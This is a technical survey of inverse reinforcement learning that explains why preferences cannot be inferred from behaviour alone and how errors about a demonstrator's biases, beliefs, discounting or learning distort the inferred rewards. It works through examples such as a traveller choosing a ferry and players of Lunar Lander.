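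Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour a wrong answer. Their main reason is that a realistic planner has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to reproduce such details. It would also have to agree with human judgments about what is rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person. In a study of a gambling puzzle, people disagreed about the rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

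The conjecture may be false. If the brain contains something like a store of wants and a separate planning process, the shortest way to describe a person's behaviour might be to describe those two parts. The true pair would then be about as simple as the policy. But the degenerate pairs are always about that simple, so the true pair would be no simpler than they are, and its negation would still be only slightly more complex. The claim that simplicity alone is insufficient therefore doesn't depend on the conjecture.

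Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the planner that ignores its input runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs in the table but still admit hybrids, such as one describing a person who acts from habit in half of all situations and enjoys every step in the rest.

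### The assumptions people already share

To choose between the pairs, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Observing behaviour cannot supply these beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's view that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. A normative assumption can be as modest as "people are usually better than chance at getting what they want", which is enough to rule out the explanation that the person hates the park and always ends up there.

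People infer one another's aims all day and often agree about them, which seems to conflict with the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. The first part of this reply follows from the theorem. The second part is consistent with children learning a lot about what people want from what people say, as they presumably do, because saying something is also an action, and a suitably perverse planner would make a person say the opposite of what they want. Anyone who learns from answers has already assumed that people usually mean what they say. Asking people what they want therefore still requires a normative assumption, though sincerity may be easier to defend than a detailed theory of human planning.

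Knowing how a person reaches a decision might, in principle, help identify their reward function. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites. If someone could read Alice's decision procedure and saw that it used the cards and ignored Bob's manner, they could conclude that she wanted the money. But they would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and working that out takes further assumptions.

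So demonstrations alone cannot establish premise 3. But in practice an observer may not need to know the planner exactly. Experiments can test how wrong a model of the demonstrator's behaviour can be before the inferred reward becomes useless.

### When irrational behaviour is more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, ran these tests on simulated people. With real people, an experimenter has no answer key: finding out what the participants truly want would require the same assumptions that the experiment is meant to test. Chan and colleagues built their simulated demonstrators by changing one part at a time of the ordinary Bellman equation,

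V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

| Bias | What changes |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | The person picks better actions more often instead of always picking the best |
| Illusion of control | T becomes proportional to Tⁿ, so with *n* above 1 the likeliest result seems even likelier |
| Optimism | The person overrates the probability of good results |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than gains, and larger amounts of either count for less per unit |
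| Caring about peaks | The highest reward along the way counts, instead of the sum |
| Myopia | γ is too small, or the person plans only a few steps ahead |

In the main experiment, the observer was given 64 possible rewards, one of which was the true reward, and saw up to 30 steps in each of 20 random environments. Each environment had ten situations and two actions. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by its log loss, −ln P(true reward), which is lower when the observer assigns the true reward a higher probability.

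When the observer knew the demonstrator's exact bias, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. The researchers had expected rational behaviour to be the most informative, but a rational person often does the same thing under many different rewards. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between an option worth 0 and one worth θ, where θ is a positive whole number. A rational person always takes the second option, so an observer cannot learn from the choices how large θ is. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with a rationality constant of 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time if θ is 1, 88 per cent if θ is 2 and 95 per cent if θ is 3, so an observer with a long enough record can work out θ exactly.

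A driving simulation showed the same effect. Drivers had to merge into a lane between two slower cars. Each driver planned three, five or seven steps ahead and had a reward function with one of four possible weights on maintaining speed.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Observer's log loss | Similarity of recovered to true weights (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
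| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The observer learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver, who merged in much the same way whatever the weight. Its log loss was close to ln 4, or 1.386, the score for guessing among four rewards. The short-sighted drivers swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. With the driver who planned three steps ahead, the log loss was close to ln 2, the score for narrowing four candidates to two and guessing between them. The similarity figures come from a second algorithm and probably overstate its performance, because Chan and colleagues started its search at the true weights.

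### When the observer has the wrong bias in mind

These gains depend on having an accurate model of the demonstrator's bias. When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality regardless of the demonstrator's actual bias, its inferences became so much worse that it could do better by ignoring the demonstrations and keeping its prior. Using the wrong model affected the inferences far more than which bias the demonstrator had.

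One of Chan and colleagues' grid examples shows how this happens. A person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to enter their plans. An observer who models the person as Boltzmann-rational assumes they considered both rewards, and concludes that the small one must be nearly as good as the large one. Each step towards the small reward makes the observer more confident of this. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so some of the harm in the results is due to the choice of measure, but a confidently wrong observer is also the most dangerous kind in practice.

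In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength still got much better results than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true even when the observer confused two forms of myopia, a short planning horizon and a low discount factor. So an observer might only need to know that a person is short-sighted, which is more realistic than knowing exactly how they plan.

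### How far small errors spread

Treating a short-sighted person as far-sighted is a large error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied what happens when the observer's model is almost right. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives the same action probabilities as the person and grows as its predictions get worse.

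Hong and colleagues first show that a behavioural model can be almost right and still lead to a badly wrong reward. Their result holds for any environment with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and for any model and any set of demonstrations. However small a divergence from the model we allow, the person could be choosing in a way that stays within it but makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible. In their example, the reward has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, and larger values favour larger actions. The observer sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But θ is really close to 0, and this person is unusually likely to choose actions in a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is tiny, the model is almost right on average, but the only recorded action falls inside that interval.

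Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this construction is adversarial, since the person's quirks have to coincide exactly with the recorded actions. Their second result excludes such cases by assuming that the policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that the log-probability of each action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount *c*. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the model and the person:

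E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(person ‖ model)],

where θ* is the true parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, and the model's predictions are those it makes for θ*.

With unlimited data, the observer picks the θ̃ that minimises the average loss, −ln P(a | s, θ), over the person's actions. Because of the curvature, the average loss at any point a distance *d* from θ̃ is at least (c/2)d² higher than at θ̃. At θ*, the average loss exceeds the lowest that any model could achieve by exactly the KL divergence. The average loss at θ̃ can't be below that lowest level, so when *d* is the distance from θ̃ to θ*, (c/2)d² is at most the divergence. Halving the divergence therefore halves the bound on the squared error, d².

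The log-concavity assumption can fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best choice when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. The probability of going up therefore falls and then rises again as θ increases, so it is not log-concave.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a short-sighted person, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence to

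2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the discount factors that the observer assumes and the person uses. With five actions, rewards up to 3, an assumed factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.9, this comes to 1,200. In their grid experiments the unknown reward lay between 1 and 4, so its squared error could never exceed 9 anyway. The theorem shows that better models tighten the guarantee, but not that any particular model is good enough.

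The experiments were more encouraging. Hong and colleagues tested simulated biases in three grids and in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the value of a goal in the grids and the position of the pad in the game. In both, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong location for the landing pad. As they mixed more of the human policy into the observer's model, the error in the inferred reward fell, with no sudden failures.

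This is the only one of these experiments with real human behaviour, and it supports working on better behavioural models. But the reward was a single number, and the model improved by moving in a straight line towards the policy that generated the data. Researchers who don't know that policy may improve a model's fit in one respect while making it worse in another.

### Learning the bias from data

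An observer could try to learn a behavioural model instead of choosing one. Shah and colleagues tested this with a neural network that serves as the planner, taking an environment and a reward and outputting a policy. Once the network is trained, the observer can work backwards through it to find the reward that best explains a policy.

To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the person's reward is known in some of the tasks, so the algorithm can learn from those tasks how the person plans. The second is that the person is close to optimal, which requires no known rewards. In that case, the algorithm starts with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and its estimates of the rewards together.

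The tests used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven cells had a reward or penalty. The twelve simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each. Each method received 8,000 policies. In the version with known rewards, the observer knew the reward for 7,000 of them and inferred it for the other 1,000. The table shows the reward a planner earned using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

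| Method | Average over all twelve | Optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 67.0 | 87.3 |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7 | 73.9 |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| Network that starts near optimal and adjusts | 85 to 86 | 86 to 89 |
| The same without the near-optimal start | −4 to 3 | −4 to 3 |
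| Exact planner for a nearly optimal person | 71.9 | 98.1 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming either standard model. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the benefit was much smaller than the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with a network. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did better in all six cases, even though its model was wrong for five of them. With noise, the learned planner did better in five of the six cases. For a demonstrator whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise, the exact planner's score dropped to 8.7 per cent, against 91.4 per cent for the planner learned from known rewards.

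The fifth row illustrates the impossibility result. Without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards were worthless. Yet one version of this method correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids with the walls moved, more than any other method. Its inferred rewards earned the same 2.6 per cent for all twelve demonstrators. This suggests that the network had learned to predict behaviour without using the reward, much like the planner in the second row of the park table.

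The method that performed best on average required knowing the person's reward in 7,000 tasks. Researchers can look up those rewards in a simulation, but with real people someone would have to state them or infer them using a behavioural model that the observer already trusts. Learning the planner from data therefore reduces the need for stated preferences but does not remove it.

### Rewards without an optimal demonstrator

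Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a behavioural model. They start from the feasible set of rewards that fit the behaviour, and replace the requirement that each demonstrator be optimal with a limit on how far they fall short. Let d_k list how often demonstrator *k* takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted, so that R · d_k measures how much reward they collect. For each demonstrator, someone declares a number ε_k, and the observer keeps only rewards that satisfy

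max_d R · d − R · d_k ≤ ε_k.

The demonstrator may lose at most ε_k compared with the best possible policy. The observer checks this for every demonstrator and keeps the rewards that pass every check.

Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set. Kim and colleagues prove that the truly optimal policy is close to optimal under the remaining rewards if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the demonstrators' declared limits are small. They also prove that no demonstrator needs to be near-optimal if the demonstrators' shortcomings differ enough that each seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator.

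They illustrate this with a 20 by 20 grid containing 20 portals that carry a person from one cell to another. Each demonstrator knows about only one portal and walks as if the others weren't there. With one demonstrator, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 under the inferred reward, and with all 20 it fell short by 0.043. Maximum entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and at every portal 19 of the 20 demonstrators did the wrong thing.

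The method also worked with a small language model trained to score answers to arithmetic problems. Solving the problems required five software tools, and each of the five demonstrators could use only one. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. Averaged over one to five demonstrators, the figure was 70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy. A reward that did not distinguish between answers would have achieved 50 per cent.

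The method assumes that the declared limits are true, rather than that the demonstrators act optimally. As in the argument for the half-maximal regret bound, a person's losses under R and −R add up to M − m, so someone who loses at most ε under R must lose at least M − m − ε under −R. Any limit below half of M − m therefore excludes the negated reward, which behaviour alone could not do, however much of it was observed. But a limit that is too small may exclude the true reward, and one that is too large excludes very little. As in Ng and Russell's method, a reward that is the same everywhere is never excluded. Kim and colleagues avoid choosing such a reward by picking the one that most separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy, which they assume is much worse.

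The limits and the baseline are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unavailable in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the system performs. Someone must be able to recognise good performance to make that check. This is easy for arithmetic, because the answers are right or wrong. For the student with the late paper, an observer would need to know how far the student fell short of what they wanted, and the simplest way to find out is probably to ask the student.

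## Demonstrators with mistaken beliefs about how the world works

An observer who fixed the road's reward at 3 and assumed that the ferry always runs gave the traveller's ferry crossing a reward of 1.61. Suppose the ferry does always run, but the traveller believes that it runs only half the time. Suppose also that being stranded at the harbour is worth 0 to them. Their choices are the same as before, 80 per cent road and 20 per cent ferry, so the softmax rule still gives 1.614 (to three decimals) as the value of setting out for the ferry. But the traveller thinks of setting out as a gamble:

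1.614 = 0.5 × R(crossing) + 0.5 × 0.

The crossing is therefore worth 3.23, more than the road. The observer infers the opposite preference, although the traveller's preferences are stable, the record is long and the softmax rule is correct. Only premise 4, that the observer knows the environment as the demonstrator sees it, is false. A system that booked this person's trips using that inference would keep choosing the road. The same softmax rule predicts that the traveller would take the ferry on 56 per cent of days if told that it always runs.

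More generally, if the traveller believes that the ferry runs with probability *p*, and being stranded is worth *s*, then

R(crossing) = (1.614 − (1 − p)s) / p.

If being stranded is worth nothing (*s* = 0), the preference reverses once *p* falls below about 54 per cent. But if it is worth 1, perhaps because the traveller can go home and work, a *p* of 50 per cent gives the crossing a reward of only 2.23, which is still lower than the road's. To interpret the record, the observer has to know the transition function the traveller believes in, which is their internal model. The observer also has to know how the traveller values being stranded, which appears in no demonstration because it never happens.

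### How much a wrong transition function can cost

To show how serious such errors can be, Rane and colleagues use a bound from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*:

|V(π₁) − V(π₂)| ≤ γR_max / (1 − γ)² × d(T, T̃).

In Rane and colleagues' version, π₁ is the policy a system learns if it accounts for the demonstrator's internal model T̃, and π₂ is the policy it learns if it assumes that the demonstrator plans with the true transition function T. R_max is the largest absolute reward. The mismatch *d* is the sum of the absolute differences between the outcome probabilities in T̃ and T, for the situation and action where that sum is largest. Shifting five percentage points of probability from one outcome to another gives a mismatch of 0.1, and the greatest possible mismatch is 2.

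With γ = 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the bound is 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. Total rewards lie between −10 and 10, so two policies can differ by at most 20, and the bound rules out just over half of that range. Once the mismatch exceeds about 0.22, the bound is above 20 and rules out nothing. The traveller's mismatch is 1, because half the probability is in the wrong place, so the bound is 90. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 990 even for a mismatch of 0.1, while the largest possible difference is 200.

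An upper bound is a limit that the loss cannot exceed. Although a small bound would be reassuring, a large one doesn't show that anyone will lose that much. Rane and colleagues call this bound tight, meaning that some cases reach it, and conclude that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch and the discount factor.

Viano and colleagues also call the bound tight, but they prove it for a different setting. Their expert has correct beliefs but acts in a different environment from the learner's, as when a self-driving car learns from demonstrations given in a car with different technical characteristics. The learner sees how often the expert visits each situation and looks for a policy that matches those frequencies in its own environment. Since the reward in their model depends only on the situation, a learner that succeeds gets the same total reward as the expert. Its loss is the difference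 between the highest total rewards attainable in the two environments, which the theorem bounds.

The pedestrian in the bike lane acts in the same environment as everyone else, but on false beliefs. Viano and colleagues' reasoning can be adapted to a learner that copies this person's visits. The bound then doubles, to 18 out of a possible 20 in the numerical example, because it has to allow for the mismatch in valuing both the best policy and the demonstrator's.

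To show that their bound is tight, Viano and colleagues give an example with a starting state and two states that can't be left, a good one with a reward of 1 per step and a bad one with a reward of −1 per step. In the expert's environment, the better action leads to the good state 95 per cent of the time and to the bad state 5 per cent of the time. In the learner's environment, it always leads to the good state. The other action always leads to the bad state in both. A learner that matches how often the expert visits each state must deliberately choose the worse action 5 per cent of the time. The mismatch between the environments is 0.1, so with γ = 0.9 the loss is γ/(1 − γ) × 0.1 = 0.9, a tenth of the bound.

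This example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but not that it grows with 1/(1 − γ)². It comes much closer to showing this if the person starts in the good place and the 5 per cent risk of slipping into the bad place recurs at every step. A learner that copies the visits then has to leave the good place on purpose with a probability of 5 per cent per step. Its total reward is 3.8 instead of 10, a loss of 6.2. So Rane and colleagues are right that small errors can cause large losses, at least when the person faces the misjudged risk repeatedly.

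Viano and colleagues also propose training the learner with an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. In their example, an opponent that acts 5 per cent of the time accounts for all the visits to the bad place, so the learner no longer has to go there by choice, and its loss falls from 0.9 to zero. Yet the upper bound for this method is 19, compared with 9 for the ordinary method, so such bounds are a poor guide to which method works better. In grid-world tests, the ordinary method did worse as the mismatch grew, while theirs stayed closer to the ideal. Their method could do slightly worse than the ordinary one when the mismatch was small, and choosing the opponent's strength requires a rough idea of how large the mismatch is.

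### Which errors in the observer's model are harmless

The bound concerns how much reward a learner loses. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study a separate question, whether the observer infers the right preferences, for misspecification in general. They suppose that the observer has unlimited data and finds a reward that explains the behaviour under its own assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses, while the demonstrator actually chooses in some other way. They ask which differences between the assumed and actual ways of choosing are harmless. A difference is harmless in a weak sense if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one, and in a strong sense if it ranks all policies the same way.

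| The observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even without an error |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any pattern of mistakes in which the best actions are the most frequent in every situation | A wrong noise scale |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong noise scale |

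The entry for Boltzmann rationality and the best policies is encouraging. As long as the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other, their mistakes don't have to follow the exponential formula, and serious mistakes can even be more common than minor ones. (The theorem also requires that the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally, but Skalse and Abate expect that most algorithms would work without this.) A demonstrator who plans only a few steps ahead can fail the first condition, because they may usually choose an action that is worse in the long run.

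A wrong noise scale is harmless because, as Villin and colleagues note and the traveller's record illustrated, it only stretches or shrinks the reward.

By contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that neither a wrong transition function nor a wrong discount factor is harmless, even in the weak sense, for any of the three standard models. The proof assumes very little about how the demonstrator chooses. For the transition function, it assumes only that behaviour depends on the average reward of an action, and not on how that reward is divided among the possible outcomes. For the discount factor, it assumes that potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged and that actions make some difference to what happens next.

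These theorems count even a slight change in the best policies as a failure. Skalse and Abate therefore suggested in 2023 that nearly correct assumptions would presumably lead to nearly correct rewards. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that this is not guaranteed. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's transition function or discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be any closer than 0.5 to the true one.

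A small example shows the idea behind the proof for the discount factor. Suppose someone values walking straight to a café at 1 and going there through a market at 0. Their discount factor is 0.9 per step, and they usually walk straight there. The observer assumes the discount factor is 0.89. Under this assumption, one reward that fits the behaviour perfectly keeps the 1 for the direct route, but gives −890 for entering the market and 1,000 for going on from there to the café. At 0.89 these cancel, since −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0. At the person's real discount factor they add up to 10, which is more than the direct route's 1, so a planner using this reward would send the person through the market.

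For the transition function, Skalse and Abate use a grid whose edges join up, so anyone who walks off one side reappears on the other. On a slippery floor, a person who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, or diagonally up and right, or down and right, and the other directions work the same way. On an ordinary floor, people go where they intend.

| Movement | Likes going right | Likes going right diagonally |
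|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under either reward, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. On the ordinary floor, the two rewards are opposites. Suppose the floor is ordinary, but a person who likes going right diagonally believes it is slippery. They head right, expecting to earn an average of 1 per step. An observer who assumes they know the floor is ordinary concludes that they like going straight right, when they dislike it.

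Both constructions depend on rewards that few people would have. If the observer's error about the discount factor were smaller, the numbers in the market example would have to be even larger. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case and that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the failures. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because discounting does not affect which policies are best. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it and someone knows that it does.

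In the traveller example, a small error in belief matters only if being stranded is very bad. If being stranded is worth 0, and the traveller thinks the ferry fails 1 per cent of the time, the crossing's inferred reward is 1.63 instead of 1.61, a negligible difference. But if being stranded is worth −1,000, the same belief raises the crossing's inferred reward to 11.7, far above the road's. Rewards as low as −1,000 are plausible when one of the outcomes is a disaster. Someone who avoids flying, for example, may do so only because they slightly overestimate how often planes crash.

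Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper also proves that small errors in the predicted behaviour, whatever their cause, can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. A person who mildly wants something and a person who mildly wants the opposite behave almost alike, so a tiny change in the recorded probabilities can make one look like the other. Excluding rewards that are small overall does not remove the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward large while leaving little at stake in any choice. The theorem of Hong, Bhatia and Dragan in the previous section, in which the error in the reward was at most proportional to the error in the model, does not contradict this. It assumed strong log-concavity, and therefore a single best-fitting reward, which Skalse and Abate say is not realistic in most cases. It also measured the numerical distance between rewards, which can be tiny even when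 the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders.

### Learning what the demonstrator believes

If the observer cannot assume that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct, it might try to learn them. For example, an observer who already knew that the crossing was worth 3.23 to the traveller, and being stranded 0, could calculate 1.614 / 3.23 = 0.5 and conclude that the traveller expects the ferry to run half the time. The observer could then use that belief to interpret the traveller's choices about other trips on the same ferry.

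Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turn this idea into a general method. They assume that people follow the softmax rule but plan with their internal model instead of the true transition function.

1. Record the person doing several tasks whose rewards the observer knows.
2. Guess an internal model T̃ that is the same for all the tasks, and a table or neural network Q_i for each task *i*, which gives the value the person attaches to each action.
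3. Adjust all of these together so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible under the softmax rule, while the values stay consistent with the internal model and the known rewards.
4. Keep the internal model, record the person doing a new task with an unknown reward, and run ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL with T̃ in place of the true transition function.

The consistency condition in step 3 is the soft Bellman equation. For each task, the method measures how far the values are from satisfying it:

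δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − Σ_s′ T̃(s′ | s, a) [R_i(s, a, s′) + γV_i(s′)].

It then looks for the internal model and values that minimise

−Σ ln π_i(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s, a)²,

where the first sum covers the recorded actions, the second covers all tasks, situations and actions, and ρ sets how heavily violations count. The observer cannot simply fit T̃ to what happened after each action, as one would when learning how the environment really works. The person was expecting some other result, which may never have occurred.

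The method needs several tasks because a useless internal model can explain behavior on a single task. If someone is walking to a target, for example, a model in which every action leads straight to the target will explain whatever they do. That model fails when the same person walks to a different target. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the internal model so that the person expects each action to do what some available action really does. This suits someone who has mixed up the buttons on a remote control, since every result they expect is one that another button would produce.

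Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated people in a 7 by 7 grid, where any of the 49 cells could be the target. The simulated people's controls were scrambled, so "left" might move them down. The method recovered their beliefs more accurately when it had more training tasks, and when the controls were scrambled the same way in every cell. Another simulated person pushed an object around a flat surface as if it had no inertia, and kept overshooting the target. The method correctly recovered this person's belief that pushing sets an object's speed directly and that the object stops when the pushing stops. Reddy and colleagues chose this mistake because a classic psychology experiment found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

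The most important test for IRL used the grid with the controls scrambled the same way everywhere. Reddy and colleagues gave the demonstrations to three versions of IRL and scored each version by the true reward a planner earned using the reward that version inferred.

| What the observer does about beliefs | Result |
|---|---|
| Assumes that the person knows the real controls | Failed to learn the rewards |
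| Estimates beliefs and rewards together | Better than random, but much worse than learning the beliefs first |
| Learns the beliefs first, from tasks with known rewards | Learned accurate rewards |

The version that estimates both together is based on simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD), an earlier algorithm by Michael Herman and colleagues. They designed SERD for a different purpose, to learn rewards from fewer demonstrations. It uses the observed movements to learn about the environment, and the actions to learn about both the environment and the reward. Their experiments assumed that the demonstrator's beliefs were correct. Reddy and colleagues dropped that assumption for the comparison, so the algorithm had to attribute every odd movement to either an unusual belief or an unusual reward.

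They connect its poor result with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's planning from their reward. They also report that their own method could in principle work without known rewards, but that learning the right internal model then usually becomes too difficult. Economists attempt something similar in structural econometrics, which Rawat and Rust describe as working back from behaviour to the discount factor, reward and beliefs that produced it. Whether choices contain enough information for this is a question of identification.

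The success of Reddy and colleagues' method therefore depends on step 1. Like Shah and colleagues' learned planner, the method needs tasks with known rewards. With real people, the usual way to create such a task is to tell someone what to do and assume that they are trying to do it. An observer can then learn about the person's beliefs without asking about them, but must first state a goal in words and rely on the person to accept it. The approach suits operators of a robot arm, who can practise on set exercises before using the arm for their own purposes. It is less clear what exercises would reveal someone's beliefs about medicine or investment.

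### What twelve people playing Lunar Lander showed

Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on nine men and three women playing the spacecraft game Lunar Lander. Hong and colleagues later found that players of this game misjudged gravity. The landing site could be in any of nine positions. Each participant read the rules, practised for 9 to 18 rounds, and then played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between participants.

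The researchers could not write down the game's physics as a formula, so they represented the players' internal model as a mixture of 100 random settings of the game, which differed in features such as engine power and speed. The players' actions made most sense in a game slower than the real one, where the forces are weaker and they would have had time to correct their course before hitting the ground.

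The assistance used this internal model to work out where a player expected each action to take the craft, then carried out whichever action would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not significant, so the players seem to have noticed that the actions they intended differed from the ones they pressed.

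This study did not test whether the method can recover what people want. The observer knew the reward for each landing site, and the assistance didn't need to infer a reward because it used only where the player was trying to go in the next step. All the evidence that IRL works better with a learned internal model comes from the simulated grid.

The study is also weaker evidence about beliefs than it may appear. Nobody knows the players' true internal models, so Reddy and colleagues rely on the success of the assistance as evidence that the models they learned were accurate. But the assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower, steadier craft might be easier to land whatever the player believes. Slow reactions could also produce the same pattern of play as a belief that the game is slow. Reddy and colleagues mention another possibility, which the next section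 discusses: people may know how something works but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to compute.

Whether a player has a false belief or slow reactions may not matter for predicting their actions. It matters more when deciding how to help, because a player with a false belief needs information, but one with slow reactions needs a slower spacecraft.

### Demonstrators who learn while the observer watches

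The method assumes that the internal model stays the same throughout the recording. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for people who have had some practice with a system but still find it unintuitive. The assumption is unreasonable for the traveller, because someone who takes the ferry one day in five and finds it running every time won't go on believing for years that it runs half the time.

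Suppose instead that the traveller starts as if they had seen one sailing run and one cancelled, and updates after each crossing. After *n* crossings, they put the chance that the ferry runs at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a crossing is worth 3.23, the probability that they choose the ferry on a given day rises from 20 per cent at the start to 42 per cent after four crossings and 52 per cent after eighteen, and approaches 56 per cent. An observer who assumes the traveller's policy is fixed will mix the early doubts with the later confidence, and may still conclude that the traveller prefers the road. If the observer knows that the traveller is learning, they can treat the rise as evidence that the crossings were better than the traveller had expected.

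Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, find that a demonstrator who is still learning a task can reveal more about their preferences than one who already knows it. In their simplest example, a person likes either apples or bananas and chooses between two actions. One action produces an apple and the other a banana, except that the results are swapped some proportion of the time. If they are swapped half the time, the two actions are equivalent, so the choices of a person who knows this reveal nothing. A person who doesn't know it will tend to repeat an action that has just produced the fruit they like, and to switch after getting the other fruit. An observer who sees both the fruit and the next choice can learn which fruit the person likes.

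Giles and Chan found the same effect with potential shaping. They built a small environment with four possible reward functions that all lead to the same final behaviour, as with the person who loves the park and the person who loves the walk there. Five hundred demonstrations from someone who had finished learning gave no information about which reward was the true one. When the demonstrator was still learning and made choices that were not too noisy, the observer became almost certain of the true reward. Rewards that lead to the same final behaviour can still produce different behaviour during learning, because a learner responds to each reward as it arrives.

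Learners were more informative than experienced demonstrators only in some cases. In a 5 by 5 grid with 25 possible rewards, the observer learned more from the learner when choices were noisy, and more from the experienced demonstrator when choices were consistent. In small random environments, each demonstration by a learner revealed less than one by an experienced person, but the learner's whole series revealed more. An experienced person repeatedly shows what they think is the best thing to do, while a learner's reactions also show what they think of the alternatives.

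These advantages depend on the observer correctly treating the person as a learner. With 25 equally likely rewards, the true one starts with a probability of 4 per cent. When the observer treated a learner in the grid as someone with a fixed policy, that probability was barely higher after 181 demonstrations. Treating someone with a fixed policy as a learner was about as harmful. Errors about how the person learns mattered less. Giles and Chan varied a setting, from 0 to 1, that controls the balance between updating on immediate results and updating on everything that follows. For a learner whose setting was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent when it assumed any value from 0 to 0.8.

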